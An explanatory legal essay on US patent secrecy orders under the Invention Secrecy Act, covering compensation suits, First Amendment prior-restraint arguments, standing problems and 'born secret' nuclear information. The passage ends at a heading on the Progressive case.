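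Patents granted after an order ends give some evidence of what the orders cover. Those released in fiscal 2014 included a method of producing warheads, two propellant formulas, a treatment for nets made of very strong polyethylene, and a radar technique. Aftergood, who follows these releases, told Brustein that they are "fairly mundane inventions that may have some relevance to the military." But these patents are a skewed sample, because agencies release what they no longer consider sensitive, and there are few of them. The office rescinded 77 orders in 2018 and told the Federation that it had no record of any of those inventions being patented afterward.

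No credible evidence supports the rumors that secrecy orders hide revolutionary energy devices, such as an engine that runs on water. The rumors probably persist in part because the 1971 review list included solar photovoltaics, which the Federation of American Scientists singled out as going beyond military technology.

Only a few private inventors have spoken publicly about their orders. The best-documented cases, apart from two 1978 orders on a cipher device and a telephone scrambler, come from interviews by Schulz and Brustein and from lawsuits. James Constant, a Californian, applied in 1969 for a patent on radar technology that could track shipping containers or parts on an assembly line. The government lifted his order in 1971. He told Schulz that he had the only viable technology when he received the order, and that the order set him back for years.

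Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic, married engineers at Detroit's water department, wanted to patent a way of confusing heat-seeking missiles by spraying liquid from the back of an airplane. They received a secrecy order in 2009, and FBI agents came to their house to make sure they took it seriously. After the couple sued in 2014, the government lifted the order, explaining that the method would suit only a few airplanes and that the equipment would be cumbersome. Brustein remarks that these reasons probably applied just as much a few years earlier.

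The case makes it hard to accept that every order prevents a real harm, but it is only one case, and it became public because the owners sued. The Federation of American Scientists (2013) called the statistics "opaque and unrevealing" because they don't show whether an order was justified, whether anyone challenged it or what damage it did. They don't show the benefits either. Measuring those would require knowing what a foreign military would have done with the invention, and for most orders even the invention is unknown.

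In at least one case, the owner's representative argued that a secrecy order had outlasted the danger. Jim Geer, whose name Schulz spells Greer, owned a ten-person software company in Alabama and had no connection to the military. In April 2000 he applied for a patent on a technique for tracking stealth aircraft, and the Air Force had it made secret. Geer was delighted at first because he assumed that the government would pay to license the idea, but it had no plans to do so. The order lasted about eight years. Hoffberg, who represented Geer, argued that by 2004 at the latest the application would have given an adversary no strategic advantage. Hoffberg also saw civilian uses for the technique in highway systems and communications, which Geer could not freely explore while the order was in force.

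Geer received his patent in 2011, but nothing came of it. He blamed the decade lost to the secrecy order, although Brustein thought the idea was unlikely from the start to lead to anything practical. In 2016 Geer applied for another patent, on tracking drones that fly too close to airports, and left out the word "stealth", hoping the Air Force would take no interest.

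## Compensation for a suppressed invention

Jim Geer expected the government to pay for his stealth-tracking idea, but the Act does not require an agency to buy an invention that it suppresses. Section 183 gives the owner a right to compensation for the damage that a secrecy order causes, for the government's use of the invention if that use results from the owner's disclosure, or for both. Some owners have obtained large sums for government use. Claims for damage from secrecy alone have done much worse in court, because the owner has to prove what customers would have done if they had been allowed to see the invention.

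### The two routes

An owner can claim compensation from the agency that asked for the secrecy order, or wait until the patent is granted and then sue. The rules below come from the U.S. Code chapter that contains section 183, *Secrecy of Certain Inventions and Filing Applications in Foreign Country*, and from court decisions on it.

| | Administrative route | Judicial route |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | An applicant whose patent the order holds back | The owner of an issued patent who has not claimed from the agency |
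| When it opens | When the Patent Office gives notice that the application is in condition for allowance | When the patent issues |
| Time limit | Six years after the patent issues | Six years, under the general limit on claims against the government |
| Who decides | The agency, then a court if the owner is dissatisfied | The Court of Federal Claims |

An owner who claims compensation from the agency can settle the whole claim with it, and the settlement is final. If the two sides cannot agree, the agency may pay up to 75 percent of what it considers just compensation, and the owner can sue for the rest. Suppose the agency values the damage at $200,000 and pays $150,000. If a court later decides that just compensation is $500,000, it awards another $350,000. The early payment can help fund the lawsuit, but the owner gets no such payment if the agency finds no damage.

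An owner who has already sought compensation from the agency can sue in the Court of Federal Claims (formerly the Court of Claims), which hears money claims against the government, or in the federal district court where the owner lives. An owner who goes straight to court must use the Court of Federal Claims.

Both routes require a patentable invention. If the examiner rightly rejects the application, the owner has no claim under section 183, however long the order lasted. James Constant, the inventor of the radar tracking system, objected to this in his 1970 petition against his order, arguing that commercial success depended on early exploitation, whether or not he got a patent. The section also gives no right to sue to people who made their inventions as full-time government employees.

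### Suing while the invention is still secret

The main evidence in a compensation suit is the invention itself, which is hard to present in court while the order still keeps it secret. The leading decision on this problem is the Second Circuit's *Halpern v. United States* (1958). In 1941 Otto Halpern devised a way for an object to escape detection by radar. He developed it at the Radiation Laboratory of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, under a contract that left the original idea his property. He applied for a patent in March 1945 and received a secrecy order in May. In July 1951 the Patent Office told him that it would allow 14 of his claims if not for the order. The Defense Department and the three armed services refused to compensate him, and he sued in 1956.

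The government argued that Halpern had to wait until it lifted the order, which had already lasted 11 years. It also argued that no law authorized a closed trial and that the state secrets privilege barred the case in any event. The privilege lets the government keep evidence out of a lawsuit, or end the suit, when a trial would reveal secrets. The Secretary of the Navy formally claimed the privilege for the application and everything related to its technical content.

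The district judge dismissed the case, but the appeals court reinstated it. The appeals court noted that the 1940 law had let inventors sue only after they received a patent, and that Congress had dropped this condition from the administrative route. It also reasoned that every suit over an active secrecy order involves secrets, so if the privilege always applied, the inventor's right would exist "only at the mercy of government officials." The court therefore read the Act as waiving the privilege, as long as the trial judge could hold a closed trial without a substantial risk of a leak. It thought this would not be difficult, because the witnesses already knew about the invention and the stenographers who had typed the Navy's letters about it could record the testimony.

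*Halpern* protects inventors less than it first appears to, because it leaves the trial judge to assess the risk. The decision also depended on Halpern already knowing the secret, so he was not asking the government to reveal one. An inventor who claims for government use may need to find out which weapons contain the invention. Nestor expects the government to succeed in invoking the privilege when a claim would require the government to disclose new classified information to the parties. The privilege is therefore a greater threat to claims for use, which have otherwise been more successful.

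There is no such waiver in suits outside the Act. In 2026 the government invoked the state secrets privilege to defeat a suit that accused it of infringing a patent and copyrights on object-based identification software, according to Law360's *Gov't Defeats IP Case By Invoking State Secrets Privilege*. There is no sign that a secrecy order was involved.

### Constant and the proof of loss

Constant sued over the setback to his business, and the Court of Claims ruled on the case twice. The government first argued that he could not sue because his order had ended before the Patent Office was ready to grant the patent, and so had not delayed it. In 1980, Judge Davis, writing for the court, held that an owner on the judicial route need not show delay. But he warned that, judging by the 1951 hearings, owners could not recover "purely speculative damages."

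Constant was the only witness at the trial in October 1981. The Court of Claims rejected all five parts of his claim in *Constant v. United States* (1982).

| What Constant claimed | Amount | Why the court rejected it |
|---|---|---|
| Lost profits | $165,523 | No evidence that any customer was ready to buy, or that the order put one off |
| Cost of fighting the order | $4,705 | Section 183 does not cover legal expenses |
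| Business losses, 1970 to 1977 | $62,184 | The figure included work on at least 30 unrelated patent applications, and the order had not caused the losses |
| Loss of the right to compete | No separate figure | The same claim as lost profits, also without proof |
| Delay in filing abroad | Not stated | The delay was real, but Constant showed no harm from it |

The evidence was weak. Two banks had refused Constant loans, but neither mentioned the order. The railroads' trade association did cite the order when it returned his proposal for tracking freight cars, but the railroads had adopted a rival optical system in 1967, and 92 percent of the cars sampled in July 1971 already carried its labels. The most telling evidence was that federal agencies did not buy the invention either, although Permit A, which was included in the order, let Constant tell government officials everything about it.

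The result seems right, but the court was harsh to fault Constant for never asking permission to describe the invention to particular customers. In 1980 it had treated his petition to rescind the order as equivalent to such a request. The Patent Office took almost 11 months to deny that petition and five months to let him discuss the application with his own lawyers.

The same problem defeated Richard Weiss, who had invented "smart wing skins", bundles of optical fiber that measure the forces on an airplane wing. At the Air Force's request, the Patent Office imposed secrecy orders in 1990 and 1992 and lifted them in 1996. Weiss received his patent in 1997, claimed compensation two years later, and sued when the Air Force refused. In *Weiss v. United States* (2001), the federal district court in Massachusetts first had to decide whether he could use the administrative route, since section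 183 opens it to an "applicant" and he already owned a patent. Chief Judge Young held that the word includes patent owners for six years after the patent issues, although he admitted that this reading strained the statute's language.

Weiss then lost because he had no evidence of damage. His orders were the mildest type, so he could have shown the invention to American companies, but he could not name an actual or potential customer. He argued that the government had in effect taken an exclusive option on his technology, which companies routinely pay for. The judge replied that the order was not exclusive, and that the question was what Weiss would have done without it. Weiss also said the wording of the orders made him believe he would lose his right to compensation if he filed abroad. The judge accepted this for the sake of argument, but found no evidence that it had caused him any damage.

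The Weiss court cited a 1980 ruling that a secrecy order does not by itself prove an injury, and a 1982 ruling that McDonnell Douglas might recover if it could prove a non-government market for its invention. Like Constant's trial, the Court of Federal Claims case *Linick v. USA* (2012) dealt with proof of actual damage and proof that the secrecy order caused it.

### Why lost sales are hard to prove

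Anna Reyes, the hypothetical engineer whose coating hides underwater vehicles from sonar, could claim compensation from the Navy as soon as the Patent Office told her in February 2023 that her application was in condition for allowance. Suppose she asks for $1.5 million, saying she would have sold coatings for 300 survey vehicles between July 2021 and March 2024, at a profit of $5,000 each.

She needs evidence for both numbers. She would normally call buyers as witnesses to show that anyone wanted 300 coatings, but after July 2021 she could not describe the coating to them, so a manager at a survey company can truthfully say only that he had never heard of it. To support the $5,000 profit, she needs a price, and nobody ever negotiated one. If a company says today that it would have bought the coating, the government can ask whether Reyes could have produced 300 on her savings, and whether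 the foreign group that published nearly the same idea in 2023 would have undercut her.

Her best evidence would come from before or after the period of secrecy. A letter of intent from May 2021 would show a buyer, a quantity and a price, and if the buyer withdrew when the secrecy order arrived, that would show that the order caused the loss. Strong sales after March 2024 would also help. But inventors who follow the usual legal advice and tell nobody before filing have no such letter, so under the Act the most careful inventors have the least proof.

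Reyes could ask for permission to show the coating to particular companies, and after *Constant* she should, since a court may hold it against her if she does not. But the House Committee on Government Operations pointed out in 1980 that this is difficult, because an inventor has to persuade a company to get a permit without telling it enough about the invention to interest it.

The committee also heard from David Pelton Moore, a patent attorney whose evidence was better than Constant's. He had invented an explosive that used rubber as a binder, and in 1955 he interested the United Mine Workers in financing its production. He filed a patent application partly because of that deal. In March 1956 he received a secrecy order, which he said ended the union's interest. He later sued the government over its alleged use of his patent but made no claim under the Act, so the suit did not test whether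 losing a backer would be enough proof.

### What the government has paid

The Patent Office and the military's patent board did not track compensation, so the board collected figures from the defense agencies for the committee's 1980 hearings. The agencies had received 29 claims since 1945. They had denied ten, settled three before litigation and settled five during it. Of the rest, five were in court, five were still pending and one was the subject of a private relief bill, a bill in Congress to help a particular person. The board and its predecessor had requested 41,432 secrecy orders since 1940, so about one order in 1,400 led to a claim. The committee concluded that the right to compensation was "more illusory than real."

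This finding needs some qualification. The small number of claims could mean that inventors were discouraged, or that most had lost little. Eight of the 19 claims no longer pending had ended in a settlement, so claimants who persisted had a reasonable chance of some payment. But the two large settlements the committee described were mainly for the government's use of the inventions. In 1961 the armed services paid International Telephone and Telegraph $1 million for past use of a radar invention, plus license fees of up to $300,000 a year. In 1977, 32 years after its secrecy order ended, General Electric received $400,000 for past use of another radar invention and $875,000 for a license. Army lawyers told the committee that the damage from secrecy was often a small part of such settlements. The committee's phrase therefore describes claims for secrecy alone better than claims for use.

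Claims for the government's use of an invention can also take many years. Farrand Optical sued in 1955 over a gun sight that the Air Force had bought from a second manufacturer. According to Dignan's *Patents*, the company won a judgment of more than $650,000 but lost it when an appeals panel ruled that it had sued in the wrong court. The full appeals court then split evenly, which upheld the company's right to sue in the court it had chosen. Judge Leonard Moore was still writing about the case in 1963.

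Later rulings have narrowed what counts as use. In 2010 the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, held that section 183 does not cover government use after the patent issues, according to the law firm Finnegan's *Honeywell Has Standing Under Invention Secrecy Act* (2010) and a companion case summary. In that case, the Navy had asked for a secrecy order on night-vision goggles that work with color displays, and the Patent Office had withheld the patent for 14 years. The trial court had ruled that the claimant had no standing, meaning no right to bring the claim, according to Courthouse News' *Inventor Of Secret Goggles Can't Sue Government*. The Federal Circuit disagreed, but told the trial court to decide whether section 183 covers only government use that results from the disclosure in the patent application. If so, an agency that developed the same idea independently would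 owe nothing under that section.

The government has a reasonable case for the system. Most orders go to government laboratories and contractors, and a contractor under an order can still make the invention and sell it to the government. Congress could have prohibited private patents in sensitive fields, as it did for some atomic energy inventions. Instead, it let inventors keep their inventions and promised to pay for the harm. A 1950 draft of the Act offered compensation only for the government's use of an invention, and the Defense Department recommended also covering the damage caused by secrecy. Its witness, Captain Robillard, said that the department had never received such a claim under the wartime law and should be willing to consider the few that might arise. He admitted that the damage would be hard to calculate but thought it should still try.

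By 1980 the defense agencies were less generous. They told the committee that an owner suffers no damage if the government was the only intended customer and did not use the invention. That makes sense if nobody else would have bought the invention, but agencies may be too quick to assume so. Conductron, which made the classified radar-absorbing tiles for the F-111, told the Air Force in 1970 that the material was ideal for commercial uses such as antenna design and echo-free test chambers. The company said it could not tell most engineers in government and industry that the material existed.

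### The takings argument

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation. In 1881 the Supreme Court said in *James v. Campbell* that this protects a patented invention in the same way as land. Inventors can argue that a secrecy order also takes their property, because they can no longer sell, license or publish the invention. If they are right, the Constitution guarantees compensation even to inventors whom section 183 does not cover.

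The government answers that a secrecy order regulates property without taking it. In Constant's case, it compared the order to the temporary confinement of tuna boats for security reasons after Pearl Harbor. The comparison fits Constant's order, which lasted 15 months, better than it fits orders that last decades.

Courts have so far avoided the question. Judge Davis wrote that even if Constant's order was not a taking, section 183 still covered his claim, because Congress can choose to pay for losses even when the Constitution does not require it to. In *Weiss*, the judge said that the government can always take property if it pays, and that the Act only specifies how it will pay. The Damnjanovics, the engineers from Detroit, added a Fifth Amendment claim and a free speech argument to their suit for compensation.

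Section 183 offers a route to compensation for owners who can use it, but not for an inventor whose application the examiner has rejected. In 1980, the Patent Office took the position that an order covers the subject matter of an application and stays in force even if the applicant abandons it. On compensation, however, the defense agencies argued that an invention had no recognizable value until the office found it patentable. The House committee objected that the government "cannot have it both ways." An inventor in this position would have the strongest reason to bring a takings claim, since the Act forbids disclosure and offers no payment.

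## Secrecy orders as a restraint on speech

Besides losing money, an inventor under a secrecy order loses the freedom to explain the invention to colleagues, in a journal or to the press, and payment under section 183 does not restore that freedom. The First Amendment, which forbids Congress to abridge the freedom of speech, may protect private inventors against such orders. The argument is strong, at least against the strictest orders, but no court seems to have decided the question in the more than 70 years since the Act took effect.

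### Prior restraint and its tests

A prior restraint is a government order that forbids speech before it takes place. American courts often allow penalties for speech after the fact, such as damages for libel, where they would not allow a ban in advance. An advance ban can keep the public from ever hearing speech that would have turned out to be lawful.

The Supreme Court established this rule in *Near v. Minnesota* (1931). A Minnesota law let judges close "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspapers as public nuisances, and a judge had closed Jay Near's paper, which accused Minneapolis officials of protecting gangsters. The Court struck down the law five to four but said the rule had exceptions. The best known applies in wartime. The Court wrote that nobody would question that a government might prevent publication of "the sailing dates of transports or the number and location of troops."

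Forty years later the Nixon administration asked the courts to stop the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court ruled for the newspapers by six votes to three. In a short unsigned opinion, the Court said that a prior restraint carries a "heavy presumption" against its validity, and that the government had not overcome it. Justice Potter Stewart wrote the phrase that later became the usual test, in a separate opinion that only Justice Byron White joined. Stewart could not say that disclosure would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people. Under this test the government has to show that the harm is almost certain, would follow quickly from the publication itself, and could not be undone.

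Maryland required cinema owners to submit films to a board of censors, and Ronald Freedman was convicted of showing one without doing so. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court reversed his conviction and set out three procedural safeguards for such licensing schemes. To ban a film, the censor must go to court and prove that the film is not protected speech, any ban before the court rules must be brief, and the court must decide promptly.

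Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, distinguish "classic" prior restraints, which have to meet Stewart's test, from "administrative" ones such as licensing schemes. A secrecy order has features of both, because it forbids disclosure of particular content and results from a screening system in which officials decide what the public may read. An inventor could therefore invoke both Stewart's test and the *Freedman* safeguards.

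### The argument against John Doe orders

The case against secrecy orders on private inventions has four premises:

1. A John Doe secrecy order forbids inventors to speak before they have spoken.
2. The information is the inventor's own. It did not come from the government, and the inventor never promised to keep it secret.
3. The government may forbid such speech in advance only if it proves that disclosure would almost certainly cause grave harm, and only if a court promptly reviews the ban.
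4. Under the Act, an agency needs only the opinion that disclosure would be detrimental to national security, and the inventor has no right to a prompt court hearing.

An order is therefore unconstitutional if it rests only on the evidence the Act requires. Some orders might still survive, because an agency may have much better evidence than that. Nestor similarly thinks the Act as a whole may be constitutional, but that a particular inventor could have a strong case against a particular order.

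The government can answer that secrecy is a condition of applying for a patent, which inventors choose to do. Locke (2019) points out that only inventors who want a US patent have to disclose their inventions to the Patent Office. In 1979, Admiral B. R. Inman, then director of the National Security Agency, made a similar point about George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee who had received an order on a cipher device in April 1978. Inman said Davida would have avoided the order if he had published in a journal.

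That argument is unconvincing because an order outlasts an abandoned application, so an inventor who gives up the patent must still keep the invention secret. The order sent to the inventors of a telephone scrambler in the same month as Davida's, reproduced in Reason's *Data Privacy*, required them "in nowise to publish or disclose the invention." The Supreme Court has also held that the government generally may not make people give up free speech to obtain a benefit.

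Inman's remark also weakens the case for the order. If his agency could have tolerated a journal article, the disclosure was probably not very dangerous, although he may have meant only that the agency had no legal way to stop one. In response to the suggestion that he had put profit ahead of academic freedom, Davida told the House Committee on Government Operations that most of any profit would go to his university, which could use it for research and rely less on outside funding.

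The first premise is weaker for Type I orders, which add little to what export law already forbids. Type III orders are the clearest prior restraints.

Who owns the information affects how the government may protect it, even though a foreign army can use a privately invented weapon as easily as a government one. The government can hold employees and contractors to their promises of secrecy, but a private inventor has made none. Nestor adds that courts issue injunctions more readily in copyright and trade secret cases, partly because people have a weaker claim to repeat other people's speech than to make their own. An inventor describing her own invention has the stronger claim.

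Nestor then argues that if the Supreme Court would not stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, which were the government's own classified documents, it should be even harder to justify silencing a private person whose patent application is one of about half a million filed each year. This goes too far. The number of applications has little bearing on how dangerous any one of them is, since a foreign government can search published patents by subject. The Pentagon Papers were also a history of past decisions, while a patent application explains how to make something.

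The most serious objection to the third premise rests on this difference. Voters needed to know how their government had conducted the war, but they have much less need for a propellant formula. A recipe can also do harm without persuading anyone. In 1980 the Supreme Court suggested that the traditional rules on prior restraint might not apply to commercial speech, which may include what an inventor tells customers. Courts have sometimes restrained technical material, as when a federal judge barred *The Progressive* magazine in 1979 from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb.

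A secrecy order covers conversations with colleagues and journal articles as well as sales talks, and the First Amendment protects scientific speech. In *Near*, the Supreme Court treated even sailing dates and troop positions, bare facts that contribute little to public debate, as exceptional cases in which the government could justify a ban. In the 1990s Patel, a federal judge in California, ruled that licensing rules for encryption software were unconstitutional prior restraints. The better view is probably that the government must still prove harm, though an invention's technical content makes that easier.

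One objection to the fourth premise is that judges defer to the executive on national security. In 2010, for example, the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving expert advice to foreign terrorist groups, and relied heavily on the government's assessment of the danger. Congress has also approved the secrecy system, which matters because Justice White stressed in the Pentagon Papers case that no statute authorized the injunction. Inventors also have some remedies, since they can petition the Patent Office, appeal to the Secretary of Commerce and claim compensation.

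These are good reasons for a judge to take an agency's prediction seriously, but the Act does not require the agency to explain its prediction to a judge. The Patent Office cannot refuse an agency's request for an order. Its Assistant Commissioner told the House Committee on Government Operations in 1980 that its role in issuing orders was "basically ministerial." The office could point out that an invention was already public, and agencies withdrew 15 orders in 1979 after it did so. Since 1958 the office had sent three appeals to the Department of Commerce, and in each case the order had ended before the Secretary ruled.

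Inman's testimony shows that an agency's opinion could be based on very little. He described Davida's order as a case in which "a middle level employee could say no." His agency was divided over whether the telephone scrambler was a threat, and he said such cases called for a "quick, snap decision." The scrambler's inventors had paid for the work themselves, so the Act required a finding that disclosure "would" be detrimental, but the order they received stated only that it "might" be.

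Courts have demanded more in the comparable case of national security letters, which are FBI demands for customer records that usually come with an order not to reveal the demand. In 2008 the Second Circuit held that if a recipient objected to the gag, the government had to go to court to justify it. The companies in those cases had learned the secret from the government, so a private inventor, who created the information, seems to have at least as strong a claim to a hearing. The lack of a hearing is the most vulnerable part of the Act, because an inventor can challenge it without knowing how dangerous the agency thinks the invention is.

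### What the Justice Department advised

The Justice Department had considered closely related questions before Congress held its 1980 hearings. In May 1978 its Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, sent Frank Press, President Carter's science adviser, an opinion on the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which require a license to export weapons and technical information about them. *Constitutionality Under the First Amendment of ITAR Restrictions on Public Cryptography* concluded that the rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint, without meaningful safeguards, when applied to cryptographic ideas that private scientists had developed without government help. A footnote mentioned the patent secrecy provisions only as another restriction that the courts did not appear to have tested.

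In 1980 the House Committee on Government Operations asked the department whether the Invention Secrecy Act violated the First or Fifth Amendment. H. Miles Foy, a lawyer from the same office, declined to say. He explained that the department avoided giving public opinions on the constitutionality of laws it had to enforce, and that without a real case any answer would either be self-serving or damage its ability to carry out that duty. He acknowledged that "any flat prohibition on private speech raises an issue under the First Amendment," and said that the government had never prosecuted anyone for violating a secrecy order.

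Speaking of the law in general, Foy said the government could stop or punish disclosures by private people under "a properly drafted criminal statute" if the danger was great enough. Without a statute, it could get an injunction only in rare cases of grave danger, or against someone who had an agreement or special relationship with it. Against anyone else, it might have "no remedy at all." A private inventor has no such agreement or relationship, so by Foy's account the government's power depends on whether the Act is properly drafted. An official's opinion that disclosure would be "detrimental" may not establish a danger great enough to justify the ban.

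Later advice was more specific about which technical speech the government may control. In *Constitutionality of Proposed Revisions of the Export Administration Regulations* (1981), the Office of Legal Counsel found that draft rules on commercial technology would subject a wide variety of protected speech to licensing. It thought that a law punishing harmful disclosures afterward could reach far more conduct than a licensing scheme. The Office's position on arms exports, summarized in *Revised Proposed International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR)* (1984), was that the government could require a license from a company that helped a foreign enterprise develop sensitive technology, but not from a university lecturer, or an engineer discussing theory with foreign friends at home, just because a listener might take the information abroad. The only exception was for special circumstances such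 as "a grave and immediate threat to national security."

An independent inventor who wants to publish an article is in much the same position as the lecturer. The comparison is imperfect because the export rules covered whole categories of information, whereas a secrecy order follows an official's review of one invention. But the department's reasoning implies that an order forbidding all disclosure needs evidence of a grave threat, and an agency can obtain a secrecy order without such evidence.

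### Why no court has ruled

In 1980 the House committee found that no court had reviewed whether a secrecy order was justified, or tested the Act against the First Amendment. Case law since then is almost as sparse. In March 2025 Nestor searched the Lexis legal database for cases that mentioned patents, secrecy orders and either prior restraint or the First Amendment. She found ten, of which four concerned secrecy orders and two included a free speech claim. In one of those two, *Clark v. United States* (2014), the plaintiff represented himself and could not identify any order against him. A search of Westlaw, another legal database, gave similar results. Neither search would find a case that is still under seal.

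The other was the suit by Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic, Detroit engineers who had invented a defense against heat-seeking missiles. In their May 2014 complaint, they argued that the Act violated the First Amendment because it "prohibits Plaintiffs from speaking of their Invention to third parties, including potential customers." The Air Force replied that the government had since lifted the order, so the couple no longer had standing, the present or imminent injury required to bring a claim in federal court. The judge agreed in September 2015, finding that the harms were "past injuries" that a declaration that the order had been unconstitutional would not undo. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the government settled the couple's compensation claim for $63,000 that December, which ended the case.

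Nestor calls this a Catch-22, because inventors must stay silent while an order is in force and lose their standing when it ends. That describes the result well, but the couple sued while still under the order. Lawyers usually call a claim moot if the dispute ends during the suit, and courts are wary when the defendant ended it. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that the government could not end a man's suit over the No Fly List merely by removing his name, because it had not shown that it would not put him back. This decision could help an inventor whose agency lifts an order while the invention is still unpublished. It would probably not have saved the Damnjanovics' claim, since they had their patent by the time the court ruled on it and the Air Force could no longer make the invention secret.

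Suing before an order is issued is no easier. An inventor named Farag applied for a patent on a cheap, fast way to separate uranium-235, the isotope used in nuclear weapons, from natural uranium. He asked for a secrecy order, and when the Defense and Energy Departments refused, he sued without a lawyer to stop publication of his application. He later added a claim for $500 million, the compensation he believed an order would have entitled him to. In *Farag v. DTRA* (2007), a federal court in Illinois held that the threat of terrorism or nuclear annihilation from someone reading the application was "too remote and generalized" to give him standing.

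The judge was asking whether Farag himself faced an injury, and the agencies responsible for nuclear secrets had already decided that his application did not need an order. Nestor therefore goes too far in reading this sentence as calling all secrecy orders into question. The case is better evidence for her other point, that inventors cannot predict what agencies will do. Even an inventor who is sure his work is dangerous may be unable to show that an order is imminent.

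People who have already been under a secrecy order face a similar obstacle if they want to stop the government from issuing more. Nestor compares them to Adolph Lyons, whom Los Angeles police had put in a chokehold during a traffic stop. In 1983 the Supreme Court refused to let him seek an injunction against chokeholds because he could not show that the police were likely to choke him again.

Inventors whose orders are still in force plainly have standing, and the Act does not forbid them to sue. But they may need the Commissioner's permission just to show the invention to a lawyer, as James Constant did. The government could also invoke the state secrets privilege. In *Halpern*, the Second Circuit found a waiver of that privilege for compensation suits, but a court might not extend it to suits over speech, because the Act gives inventors no similar right to bring them. An inventor could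 instead publish in defiance of the order and raise the First Amendment as a defense, at the risk of prison and the loss of the patent.

The government also tends to lift orders that inventors fight publicly. It lifted Davida's order within two months, after newspapers across the country had reported it, and the order on the telephone scrambler after about six months of similar publicity. The Army refused the scrambler inventors' request for $2.5 million because the order had ended before it could hold back a patent. Counting the Damnjanovics' order and the three appeals to the Secretary of Commerce, an order ended before anyone ruled on it in at least six cases. The government may simply drop weak orders once someone makes it reconsider them, but that still means the orders most likely to lose in court rarely get a ruling.

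### Nestor's proposed repairs

Nestor proposes making courts better able to review an order while the invention is still secret. She also proposes a way to preserve an inventor's standing after the order ends, much as the law sometimes pauses a filing deadline for people who could not have sued in time.

The first change is practical. *Halpern* showed that a court can hold a closed trial about a secret invention, and the Court of Federal Claims has published guidelines for handling classified information. Congress would need to let inventors challenge the order itself, extend the *Halpern* waiver to those suits and set a deadline. Congress has already written a similar procedure for national security letters. Since 2015, a recipient who objects to the gag can notify the government, which has 30 days to ask a court to keep it in place. If Congress copied this for secrecy orders, the agency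 would have to bring the case and justify the order, as *Freedman* requires. The burden would be small, since John Doe orders are few and many recipients would not object.

Such hearings would still be unequal, because the inventor does not know the agency's reasons, which may be classified. If the military were secretly using the same technique, for example, the judge could read the evidence in private, but the inventor could not respond to it. The judge would also need a clearer standard than "detrimental to the national security." The House committee recommended in 1980 that Congress require a more demonstrable showing of damage to the national defense, and that it consider letting the Commissioner refuse an agency's request. Those proposals would complement Nestor's, since a hearing would achieve little if the law required only the agency's opinion.

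Her second change would not work in the form she suggests. Congress sets filing deadlines and can extend them, but it cannot waive the standing requirement, which comes from the Constitution's limit of federal courts to actual disputes. Congress can, however, create a remedy for a past injury. In *Uzuegbunam v. Preczewski* (2021), officials at a Georgia college had used a speech policy to stop a student from speaking about his religion on campus, and the college then dropped the policy. The Supreme Court let the case continue because the student had asked for nominal damages, a token sum that recognizes a violation of rights.

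The Damnjanovics could not have used this approach, because the United States has not consented to pay damages for violating the First Amendment. Congress could consent for secrecy orders and set a small fixed payment for any order that a court finds unconstitutional. An inventor would not have to prove lost sales, and the government could not end the claim just by lifting the order. The government could still offer a settlement, which an inventor who had spent years unable to sell the invention might well accept.

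## "Born secret" information and United States v. Progressive

In 1979 the government asked a court to stop *The Progressive*, a small magazine, from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb. The case, *United States v. Progressive*, arose under the Atomic Energy Act and did not involve patents or secrecy orders. It matters to private inventors because the Act treats some ideas as secret from the moment anyone has them. Lawyers call such information "born secret" or "born classified", and this case is the closest American courts have come to deciding whether Congress can impose that secrecy on a private person's own ideas.

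### What counts as Restricted Data

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 protects a category of information called Restricted Data. This category covers "all data" concerning the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. The only exception is data that the government has declassified or removed from the category.

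Information can meet the definition of Restricted Data without an official's decision, government funding or a patent application. According to Quist's *Security Classification of Information*, a history of the classification rules, the government cannot put information into this category and can only release information from it. If a physics student working at home finds a new way to enrich uranium, her notes are Restricted Data on a literal reading of the Act, even if nobody in government knows they exist.

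The Act does not forbid her to have the idea, but it limits whom she can tell. Quist thinks someone in her position could lose the right to keep her own work. Energy Department witnesses told the House Committee on Government Operations in 1980 that the Act does not prohibit mere possession. They were probably right, since the disclosure offense applies to people who communicate the data. That offense also requires a guilty state of mind. In 1979 the maximum penalty was ten years in prison for someone who had "reason to believe" the data would be used to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, and life for someone who intended it.

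Congress created the "born secret" category in 1946. An early draft of the law would have left basic nuclear science free and restricted only the related technical information, but legislators struggled to separate the two. News of Soviet spying in the United States and Canada then pushed them toward controlling both. In its 1979 briefs, the government added that sensitive information might otherwise get out before officials could assess it. It also called the idea "not so surprising" because the 1946 Act had made the production of nuclear material a government monopoly. That argument was somewhat weaker by 1979, because the 1954 Act had opened nuclear power to private industry and encouraged the spread of technical information.

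### Patents on nuclear inventions

The Atomic Energy Act has its own patent rules, which the House Committee on Government Operations described as they stood in 1980. Nobody could patent an invention useful only in an atomic weapon. If an invention had other uses, the patent did not cover its use in weapons. The Energy Department concluded that weapon design information could not be private property. Inventors could still seek patents on ship reactors, uranium enrichment and plutonium production, even if the application contained Restricted Data.

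The Act also gave anyone who invented something useful in producing or using nuclear material or atomic energy six months to either report it to the department or apply for a patent. The department could inspect these patent applications. Unlike other inventors, a nuclear inventor therefore could not lawfully avoid the government's attention by not applying for a patent.

In 1979 the Energy Department sponsored the renewal of 1,117 secrecy orders. Of these, 924 covered inventions by the department or its predecessors, and 117 protected the secrets of foreign governments. The other 76 covered privately owned applications, all of which contained Restricted Data. Officials could recall only one case in 14 years of an order on a private invention without Restricted Data, and it concerned nuclear power in space.

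Even when information is already secret by law, a secrecy order holds back the patent and gives the inventor a right to seek compensation under the Invention Secrecy Act. The Atomic Energy Act provides for a board that considers awards and royalties, but it gives no equivalent right to compensation when an invention turns out to be Restricted Data. An inventor in this field may therefore be better off with a secrecy order than without one.

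### Morland's article

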